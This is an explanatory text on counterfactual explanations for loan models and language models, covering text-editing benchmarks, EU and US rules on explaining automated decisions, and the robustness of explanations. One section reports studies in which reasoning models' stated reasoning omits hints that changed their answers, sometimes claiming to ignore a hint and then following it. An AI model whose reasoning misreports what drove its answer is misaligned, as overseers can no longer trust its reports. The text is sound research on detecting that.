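A loan form lists each feature separately, so an auditor can change the applicant's income by typing a new number in one box. A language model that predicts a restaurant's star rating from a review instead receives a single string of words, such as "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". The auditor has to decide what counts as one thing in that text before measuring the effect of changing it.

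There are at least four ways to change the rude waiter:

- Delete the word "rude". This leaves "but waiter", which is hardly English and may be unlike anything in the training data.
- Replace "rude" with "friendly". The review now reads "but friendly waiter", as if friendliness were a fault.
- Change the description of the service from bad to good. A careful editor would write "and friendly waiter", which also replaces "but".
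- Remove any description of the service, leaving "Excellent lobster and decor".

The last two change a concept, meaning a property of the text that a reader would recognise, such as how it describes the service. People usually want to know about these changes, but they are harder to make without changing something else. For example, if a reviewer complains that the waiters shouted orders across the room, rewriting the review to make the waiters polite also makes the restaurant quieter.

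Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit to a text changes both the concept and the wording, because a concept can only enter a prompt in some particular wording. Having a language model write the edit doesn't solve this problem. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) concedes that a model told to make a text angrier may change other things too, and recommends checking the model's rewrites.

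### The effect of a concept

The individual causal concept effect is the text version of the effects in earlier sections:

effect = f(edited text) − f(original text)

If a model gives the original review a 20% chance of being a five-star review and the edited one a 70% chance, the effect on that probability is +50 percentage points. In the formal definition, the edited text is what the same person would have written after the same visit had only the service been different. Nobody can observe that text, so researchers need a substitute, and choosing one is most of the difficulty.

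For *CEBaB*, the first large benchmark, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to edit 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable, changing how each one described the food, service, ambiance or noise and leaving everything else alone. The originals and edited versions total 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text's aspects and five gave it a star rating. In 99% of cases, most labellers agreed that the edit had achieved its goal, although many edits rewrote more than half of the review.

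The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the ratings. They could then compare the average effect of changing an aspect from negative to positive on readers and on the model:

| Aspect | Effect on readers' ratings (stars) | Effect on BERT's predictions (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

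The order is the same in both columns, but the model responded to service about 45% more strongly than readers did.

Abraham and colleagues also tested whether six explanation methods could estimate these effects without seeing the human edits. They compared the methods with a crude alternative, which finds another real review with the labels that the edited one should have, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for that review and the original. This alternative did at least as well as nearly all of the six methods.

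Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, improved on this in two ways. They had language models write the edits, with instructions about which other concepts to keep fixed, and they trained a better system for finding matching reviews. They measured how far each estimated effect was from the effect of the human edit, where 0 is a perfect match:

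| Source of the altered text | Error with one text | Error when averaging ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the new label | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Model-written edits clearly won, although matching was up to 1,000 times faster.

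A newer benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), reverses the ranking from these two studies. Its texts are generated from a structural causal model, whose equations set the facts about an imaginary job applicant, nurse or patient. GPT-4o then writes a text of about 300 words from those facts. To make the altered version, the researchers change one fact, use the equations to update the facts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same background details. Across five models, edits written by language models had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best matching method.

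Toker and colleagues suggest that the two benchmarks give conflicting results because they define the right answer differently. In CEBaB, it is the text a human editor wrote, and language models are good at imitating human editors. In LIBERTy, it is the text the causal model would have produced, and the matching methods choose from texts produced by that same model. So neither result shows that one approach is better in general.

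### Checking a model's stated reasons

Language models can also give reasons for their answers, and researchers call these reasons faithful if they reflect what actually influenced the answer. Changing one item in the prompt gives a simple test:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert or alter one item, and ask again in a new conversation.
3. If the answer changes, check whether the new explanation mentions the item.

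In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed a version that inserts random words. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) makes 20 such insertions in each case, putting a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) gives two examples from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "exultantly" changed the answer from "neither" to "contradicts". Adding "grayish" changed it from "neither" (99.8% probability) to "follows" (93.8%). The model's explanation mentioned the added word in the first example but not in the second.

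*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the test provides no information about the explanation if the answer stays the same. The test is also easy to pass for the wrong reason, since an explanation that repeated the whole prompt would always mention the inserted word.

Deleting an item requires a different check, because nobody would expect the new explanation to mention the deleted item. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) therefore estimates how much each concept in a question affects the answer and compares this with what the explanations mention. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the explanations typically mentioned what people did and left out their identity.

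Most of the recent tests add a hint to the prompt. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that suggesting an answer in the prompt could change a model's answer even when its written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

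In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that invited them to defer to someone's opinion only 53.9% of the time. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

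These rates depend on who or what decides whether a model has acknowledged a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rates also depend on whether one reads the model's working or its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, only the working mentioned the hint, and in 0.5%, only the final answer did. A person who saw only the final answers would miss most of the mentions. But a keyword is weak evidence of an honest account, because a model can mention a hint, write that it will ignore it, and then give the answer the hint suggested.

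### Asking a model what would change its answer

A more direct approach is to ask the model for a counterfactual explanation of its own answer. One can check the explanation by giving the altered input to the same model in a new conversation.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts written out as text. With so few facts, the researchers could run each model on every possible combination of values and find the smallest change that reversed its answer.

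When simply asked for a change that would reverse the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 in 46% of cases chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Similarly, telling our loan applicant that an income of a million would have been enough doesn't show how much more they needed to earn.

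When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the answer, the models usually made a change that was too small. On the income task, the share of changes that reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 14.9% of the time, compared with 2.9% without that request. In a check with one model, 91% of the changes that had failed still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so unstable answers don't explain the failures.

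Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues found better results for large models on ordinary text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). They asked ten models from 2024 to edit film reviews and short passages so that the model's own classification of the text would change. With the basic prompt, the smallest Llama model succeeded on 3% of the film reviews and the largest on 82%, while the largest Qwen model reached 94%. Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

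The two studies are compatible. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" reverses the verdict on a film review, and making that edit doesn't require knowing exactly where the model's threshold lies. Kalyvas and colleagues also didn't measure whether a smaller edit would have worked. Numerical targets are harder. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model had to rewrite a maths problem so that its answer would be 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26.

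Predicting the effect of a proposed change may be easier than finding one that matters. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for odd responses to real users' prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause. They then asked models to predict which edits had mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 made predictions about another model from only the conversation and the proposed edit. Given one edit that mattered and one that didn't, it would rate the first as more likely to matter about 81% of the time.

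Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models on thousands of these experiments to predict how edits would affect their own behavior. Both improved a lot and became about as accurate as Opus. But when the researchers trained two small models to predict both themselves and each other, each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. This suggests that the models had learned the target's behavior from the experiments and had no special access to their own workings.

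Explanations can still be useful without such access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and finds that models' explanations of themselves do help. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write such explanations. These helped weaker observers but misled stronger ones, because they often included specific, confident claims that were wrong.

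*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in other circumstances. It proposes letting the model send the altered question to a fresh copy of itself, which measures the effect of the change instead of relying on the model's guess.

### Random variation between runs

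Language models usually choose each word at random, using probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can get different answers. The effect of an edit is therefore a change in how often the model gives a particular answer. Suppose an edit has no effect, and the model answers yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time to both the original prompt and the edited one. If we run each prompt once, the two answers will still differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

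The remedy is to run each prompt many times and compare the rates. If the model says yes about half the time, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two prompts is:

| Runs per prompt | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±44 points |
| 30 | ±25 points |
| 100 | ±14 points |
| 1,000 | ±4 points |

Ten runs are therefore enough to detect only very large effects. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 runs in their main tests. They counted an edit as mattering if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as not mattering if the change was at most 15, and they left out edits that fell in between.

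If the answer is a single word and the software shows the model's probabilities, one can subtract the probabilities before the edit from those after it instead of sampling answers. This also detects effects too small to change many answers. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words in biographies of professors and nurses, the probabilities shifted in a consistent direction, but the answers changed only 0.7 points more often than they did after ordinary rewording. For longer responses, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares the whole range of responses before and after an edit, using numerical representations of their meaning.

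### Variation from rewording

Repeating the runs doesn't remove the effect of wording. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1's answer changed in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed in 14.1%. Without this comparison, the first figure would look like strong evidence that the model responds to gender.

They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that changes the same proportion of the text, because larger paraphrases change more answers. When they applied this to an earlier study that had concluded that gender and writing style affected models' medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All 5 were for adding expressive language, such as "really" and exclamation marks, and all were on the smaller of two models. Checking only for random variation would have been misleading, because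 14 of 24 combinations of edit, task and model had effects larger than random variation, but 12 of those effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

A result like this doesn't prove that gender has no effect. The earlier study's dataset had only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. Counting changed answers also doesn't show whether most of them changed in the same direction, so Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the direction of an effect whenever there is reason to expect one.

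Ordinary significance tests don't take wording into account. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) observes that they often give a significant result after a rewording that should make no difference. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) prove that two standard tests are invalid when the wording varies. They propose a replacement that compares the results with those from randomly reshuffled data.

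Spreading the runs over many wordings is therefore usually better. Suppose an edit's effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the model answers yes about half the time, and we run each version 300 times in total. With a single wording, the standard error of the average effect is about 10.8 points, mostly because the effect varies between wordings. With 30 wordings and 10 runs of each version per wording, it is about 4.5 points.

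### What one pair of prompts can establish

Karvonen and colleagues investigated a case in which a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". The model gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

That difference is far too large to be random, so this one pair of prompts shows that the renaming changed the model's response to this script, but not why. The model might have responded to the meaning of "max" and "min", to the length of the names, or to something else about them. When the researchers tried other names, "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, produced the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Since those last two names are also long, length is an unlikely cause, and the suggestion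 of a range is much more likely.

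## Giving people reasons for automated decisions

Wachter and colleagues name three reasons people may want an explanation of an unfavourable decision: to understand it, to contest it, and to find out what to change to get a better one next time. An explanation that serves one purpose may be useless for another.

Suppose the lender tells our applicant only that an income of 62.5 would have been enough. Suppose also that a clerk had typed savings of 25 when the applicant had 45. With the correct figure, the score would have been 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 45 = 43, enough for the loan. Because the lender's statement leaves out savings, it gives the applicant no reason to check that entry and so doesn't help them contest the decision. The lender also hasn't told them how to earn 62.5, or what would happen to their savings if they did.

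### What caused a decision and what would justify it

A counterfactual explanation shows what an output depended on, not whether the output was right. For example, the lender that deducts 5 points from anyone who lives in the south of the city gave a score of 36 to an applicant there with an income of 50 and savings of 35. The same applicant would have scored 41 in the north. "You would have got the loan if you had lived in the north" is therefore true, but it doesn't justify the deduction. To do that, the lender would have to show that the address helps to predict repayment and that the law allows its use, and running the model can't establish either.

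The lender could just as truthfully tell this applicant that an income of 60 would have been enough. That sounds unobjectionable, but it leaves out the postcode, even though the applicant would have been approved without the postcode deduction. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that because counterfactual explanations favour features that are easy to change, they may conceal that a decision depended largely on a fixed characteristic such as race. Such explanations may even persuade people that the result was under their control.

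The opposite mistake is to give a reason that sounds acceptable but played no part in the decision. A lender might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because of a short credit history, when its model doesn't use credit history. The applicant may be satisfied with this false explanation, since many people would accept a short credit history as grounds for refusal.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

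In the leading European case on explanations, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the complaint of a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information, and the agency went to court, arguing that the information was a trade secret. It had told CK her score and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. But that score indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

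CK won in 2019, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, and she went to court again. An expert appointed by that court said the agency should disclose at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

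The expert also wanted the agency to disclose other scores produced by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check the explanation. The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

The judgment of 27 February 2025 recognises "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The right exists mainly to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Under paragraph 59, neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't use either.

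In paragraph 62, the Court of Justice comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It says that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This allows a national court to accept such an explanation in a case of this kind, but the Court of Justice did not require counterfactual explanations or rule that they are always enough.

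The wording refers to changes in the data, which suggests changing entries on a form, but it doesn't say whether the other entries should stay fixed. It also leaves open whether the "result" is the score or the decision. A lender could cover both with a short table:

| Change to the form | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 31 | refuse |
| income 10 higher | 35 | refuse |
| savings 10 higher | 37 | refuse |
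| both 10 higher | 41 | approve |

This would probably be a safer answer than saying only that an income of 62.5 would have been enough. Paragraph 61 requires an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the process used, and the statement about income omits savings.

A separate part of Article 15 gives people access to the data themselves, so our applicant could discover the clerk's mistake. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

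### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

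In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, including a restructuring of Article 22, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the restructuring. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations on a final text can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). An article of 17 November by Muna Turki, listed on netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the GDPR changes as planned. Article 22 therefore remains in force as it was when CK brought her case.

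### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Many decisions fall outside Article 22 because a person makes the final choice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

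The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes Annex III as covering areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. An explanation of the score may not be enough under Article 86. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 31 and refuses the loan, but would also have refused at 41 because of something in the interview. The model would have returned 41 for a different form, but the applicant still would not have got the loan.

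In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For systems listed in Annex III, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. These sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties of companies that supply or use them.

Article 86 is in a later chapter, headed "Remedies", and the postponement doesn't mention it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the wording of Article 86. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 therefore applies, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date.

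Even so, a company could raise two objections to a request made before December 2027. First, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. Second, under the amending regulation, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III takes effect only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. The exemption for existing systems refers to the whole Act, so a lender with an old model might rely on it to refuse an explanation. The delay doesn't cover Article 86, but the text alone doesn't settle either objection, so it would be risky to promise an applicant that the right is already enforceable against every lender.

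### Principal reasons for refusing credit

US lenders had to give reasons for refusals long before anyone proposed counterfactual explanations. Barocas and colleagues describe the rules as they stood in 2019. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons. These must be the actual reasons and include every principal factor. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a list of up to four key factors, and lenders usually give no more than four reasons under Regulation B too.

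A sample form lists reasons such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice can list length of residence without saying that the applicant hadn't lived at their address long enough. Congress nevertheless wanted the notices to teach people where their applications fell short.

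Neither the statutes nor the regulation precisely defines a principal reason. The official interpretation, first published in 1985, gives two ways to find one. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum needed to pass.

These methods can give different reasons for the same refusal. Our applicant gets 16 points for income and 15 for savings. All applicants have a mean income of 50 and mean savings of 30, which earn 20 and 18 points. Suppose that those who only just passed have a mean income of 46 and mean savings of 36, which earn 18.4 and 21.6 points:

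| Comparison group | Income points below average | Savings points below average | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 4 | 3 | income |
| Applicants who just passed | 2.4 | 6.6 | savings |

The shortfalls in the top row are the applicant's Shapley values from earlier with their signs reversed so, like those values, they don't show what change would lead to approval. The applicant could close the whole income gap by reaching 50 and still be refused with a score of 35.

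Both methods assume the model assigns separate points to each factor, as a traditional scorecard does. A neural network with interactions between features doesn't assign such points, so the lender must first choose how to divide the score among the features. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use either official method, and they warn that turning a vague legal concept into a formula may make it look more exact than it is.

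They also argue that principal reasons and counterfactual explanations serve different purposes. Principal reasons tell people what counted most heavily against them, even if they can't change it. Counterfactual explanations tell them how they could have got a different decision, which may involve a minor factor that is easy to change. An applicant with a past bankruptcy and slightly too little income might need to hear about the bankruptcy to understand the refusal, and about the income to plan the next application.

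### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions that people make when they treat either kind of explanation as useful advice.

Counterfactual explanations rely on the assumption that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. People increase their income by finding a new job, getting a raise or working longer hours, and each of these may change other features too. Suppose a lender adds income in thousands to five times the number of years in the current job, and requires a total of 60. An applicant who earns 40 and has been in the job for two years has a total of 50, and the lender tells them that an income of 50 would have been enough. If they move to a new job that pays 50, their years in the current job fall to zero and their total is still 50.

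If the applicant takes a new job that pays 52, their years in the job fall to zero, so their total is 52 and the lender refuses them again. If they stay another year and get a raise to 45, their total is 45 + 15 = 60, and they qualify on less than the stated income. The explanation was true, but following it literally leads to a worse result than waiting. It should at least have included a warning not to change jobs.

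An explanation's usefulness also depends on how long the suggested change would take. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a credit applicant needs either $5,000 more income or six more months in the same job. If earning the raise would take six months of exhausting work, the applicant might as well wait. Someone who needs credit now and can move to a better-paid job might prefer to hear about income.

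Another assumption is that the training data can show which changes are comparable. Searches for the smallest change usually scale each feature by how much it varies among applicants. One lender's data might make an extra year of employment equivalent to $5,000 of income, and a competitor's might make it equivalent to $10,000. The lenders could then give the same person different advice, although neither figure measures how hard the changes would be. The difficulty of a change also varies from person to person, and even the applicant may find it hard to describe.

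Explanations also tend to leave out the rest of a person's life. Staying in a job may improve someone's chances of getting a loan, but it would be a poor choice if another employer offered much better health insurance. A higher income has benefits beyond credit, so an applicant might sensibly prefer to increase it even when another change would win approval more easily.

The remaining assumption is that the model stays the same, responds consistently in one direction, and makes a yes-or-no decision. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed for five or more, so someone who aims for four years and overshoots would be refused. Loans also come with interest rates, so the decision is not only whether to approve. A borrower who would accept only a low rate gains little from learning how to qualify for a high one, and may not realise that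 the advice applies only to the high rate.

### Who chooses the explanation

Lenders could give better advice if they knew more about each applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because people would have to give up privacy to receive explanations meant to increase their control over their lives. The researchers acknowledge that sharing private information can be worthwhile, as when someone hires a lawyer. But a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to act in the client's interest.

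The lender also gains power by choosing which true statement to make. For example, it could explain how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most money, and the applicant could not tell from the explanation that another rate was available.

Giving people many explanations, or a tool for trying out changes, would leave more of the choice to them, but it would also reveal more of the model, which lenders often want to keep secret. Our applicant's lender would reveal its whole rule with two explanations. Suppose it says an income of 62.5 would have been just enough with savings of 25, and savings of 40 just enough with an income of 40. Anyone who knows the formula is linear could draw a line through these two points and work out the decision for every possible applicant. More complicated models would take more explanations to reveal, but lenders using them would face the same conflict.

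I think the case for secrecy is weakest when someone wants to contest a decision. The Court of Justice offers a partial solution, which is to let a judge or regulator examine the model and decide how much of it the applicant needs to see.

### Advice about actions

Researchers use the word recourse for something a person can do to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue that advice about recourse should recommend actions in the world instead of describing an altered form. They treat each action as an intervention in a structural causal model and look for the one with the lowest cost:

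minimise cost(action), subject to f(x after the action) ≥ t

Here "x after the action" includes every feature that changes as a result. Pearl's procedure of abduction, action and prediction computes it.

This can change which feature the advice is about. Suppose that adding a thousand to either income or savings takes our applicant the same effort. If the other feature stays fixed, the applicant needs 15 more in savings or 22.5 more in income, so saving looks easier. But if half of any extra income goes into savings, as in the equation from earlier, the applicant needs only 12.9 more in income, and earning more becomes easier. The applicant would still need 15 more in savings, because savings don't influence income in that equation. In general, an altered form correctly describes the result of an action if the features the person changes don't influence any others.

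If the equations are wrong, the applicant may reach an income of 52.9 and be refused again. A lender that doesn't know how income affects savings could tell the applicant that they need "an income of 62.5 and savings of at least 25". The applicant can then check their savings before reapplying.

### Getting approved and being able to repay

An action that is certain to win approval may not make the applicant more likely to repay. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup distinguish between acceptance, which means getting the favourable decision, and improvement, which means changing the actual outcome the model is supposed to predict. In their example, a visitor who takes cough drops before a Covid screening may achieve acceptance without improvement.

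Suppose people with savings usually repay because they are careful with money, not because of the savings themselves. The lender's model can still use savings to predict repayment, since they indicate carefulness. But if an applicant uses a gift to raise their savings from 25 to 40, the model approves them even though their chance of repaying hasn't changed. If many applicants do this, savings will stop indicating who is careful. The lender may then give savings less weight, which would hurt people who saved the money themselves.

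König and colleagues therefore propose recommending only actions likely to bring about improvement, and designing the decision system to remain accurate after people have acted on the advice. People who improve would then usually get approved too. This requires knowing what causes people to repay, as well as how the features influence one another, and refused applicants provide no repayment records that could help identify those causes.

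The proposal suits an applicant who would have defaulted. It is less helpful to someone the model wrongly refused, who would have repaid and so has nothing to improve. That person needs a way to contest the decision, or to know what the model will accept. A lender usually can't tell which applicants were wrongly refused, so it shouldn't present its advice as if every refusal showed a fault in the applicant.

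### Whether explanations help the people who receive them

Experiments suggest that people prefer counterfactual explanations to causal ones, which give a reason in the form "because your income was low", even though they learn no more from them. In a controlled study reported by Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne in 2022, 127 volunteers tried to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. People who saw counterfactual explanations made more accurate predictions than people who saw no explanation, but did no better than people who saw causal explanations. People were still more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations and trusted them more.

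Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne found a similar pattern in 2023, in four experiments with 731 participants. The AI system made decisions about either a familiar subject, drinking and driving, or an unfamiliar one, chemical safety. Participants rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but were no better at predicting the system's decisions. Counterfactual explanations did improve their accuracy more than causal ones when participants made the decisions themselves.

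Satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people can do with an explanation. These participants were also predicting or making decisions in an experiment, not trying to find an error in their own file or qualify for a loan. The results mainly concern understanding and provide little evidence about whether explanations help people contest decisions or obtain better ones.

The type of counterfactual matters too. In another experiment from 2022, Ulrike Kuhl, André Artelt and Barbara Hammer had beginners learn the rules of an unfamiliar game using counterfactual explanations. Those who saw the smallest changes learned more than those who saw changes chosen to be plausible by resembling the training data, although the two groups rated their experience about equally. Plausible changes may still be better advice for a loan applicant.

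## How stable the explanations are

For a fixed, deterministic model and a stated form, a direct effect is exact. Anyone who recalculates the effect of raising the applicant's income from 40 to 60 will get +8 again, without the random variation found in language models.

A counterfactual explanation of a loan decision holds only for the model that made the decision and the application form it used. The explanation can change when the lender retrains the model, or when someone fills a gap or corrects a mistake in the form. Many explanations can also be true of the same decision, and the lender chooses which of them the applicant hears.

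### An updated model

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that an income of 62.5 would have been enough. A year later the applicant earns 62.5 and still has savings of 25. Meanwhile the lender has retrained its model on newer loans, and the score is now

0.35 I + 0.65 S

The new form scores 0.35 × 62.5 + 0.65 × 25 = 38.1, so the lender refuses again. Approval now requires an income of (40 − 16.25) / 0.35, or about 67.9. The direct effect of raising income from 40 to 60 fell only from 8 points to 7, but that was enough to make the advice fail.

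The lender could have given other explanations, and one of them would have held up better:

| Form | Score under the old model | Score under the updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Income 62.5, savings 25 | 40 (approve) | 38.1 (refuse) |
| Income 55, savings 30 | 40 (approve) | 38.75 (refuse) |
| Income 40, savings 40 | 40 (approve) | 40 (approve) |

The advice to save more still works under the new model because the two weights add up to 1 in both formulas, so anyone with 40 of each scores 40. Nobody could have known from the old model alone that this advice would still work. An applicant who saves half of every raise, as in the earlier savings equation, is also less affected by the change, since the income they need rises only from 52.9 to 54.4.

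### Equally accurate models

Even when a lender has learned nothing new about borrowers, retraining its neural network from different starting weights can produce an equally accurate model that treats the same person differently. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) illustrates this with an applicant who needs £5,000 more income to be approved by one model and £15,000 more under another, equally accurate model.

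Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, compared two models of credit risk trained on the German credit data. They used one model, made of many small decision trees, to generate a varied set of counterfactuals for a typical person. Fewer than half also worked for the other model, a logistic regression. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none.

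Even tiny differences in training can matter. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (2021), Black, Fredrikson and colleagues generated counterfactuals for one network and tested them on 100 others, which differed only in their random starting weights. They then did the same with 100 networks that each lacked one record from the training data. For one standard method that looks for the smallest change, the share of counterfactuals that failed was:

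| Dataset | One training record removed | New starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 36% | 56% |
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 55% | 61% |
| Taiwanese credit | 27% | 72% |
| Epileptic seizures | 64% | 77% |

Another smallest-change method failed 94% of the time on the seizure data under both kinds of change. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for classifiers built on a pretrained network. Replacing only the final classifying part changed the counterfactuals but left accuracy largely unchanged.

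Failure rates near one half occur because a search for the smallest change stops as soon as the altered application passes, which puts the result almost exactly on the threshold. If retraining is as likely to lower the score there as to raise it, about half of these explanations will fail, however good the new model is. Most real applicants score further from the threshold, so the same retraining does not change most decisions.

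Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, found that new starting weights changed only 4.6% of a network's predictions on average across four datasets. Yet on the breast cancer data, the same kind of change made half of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method fail. Depending on the dataset, an average of 52% to 68% of that method's counterfactuals remained valid across eight kinds of model change, including new data and new architectures.

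### Asking for more than the minimum

A robust counterfactual should still work after the model changes. Most methods for finding one add a margin. Suppose the lender expects the weight on income to stay between 0.35 and 0.45, with the two weights still adding up to 1. The least favourable case for an applicant with savings of 25 is a weight of 0.35, so the robust advice is an income of 67.9. If the lender then keeps the old model, the applicant will have earned 5.4 more than necessary.

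The margin can also affect which feature the applicant is advised to change. If the weight on income could fall to 0.3, the applicant would need an income of 75. That is a distance of 3.5 on the earlier scale, which divides income changes by 10 and savings changes by 5. Raising savings to 40 is a distance of 3 and needs no margin, so the search would select that change instead.

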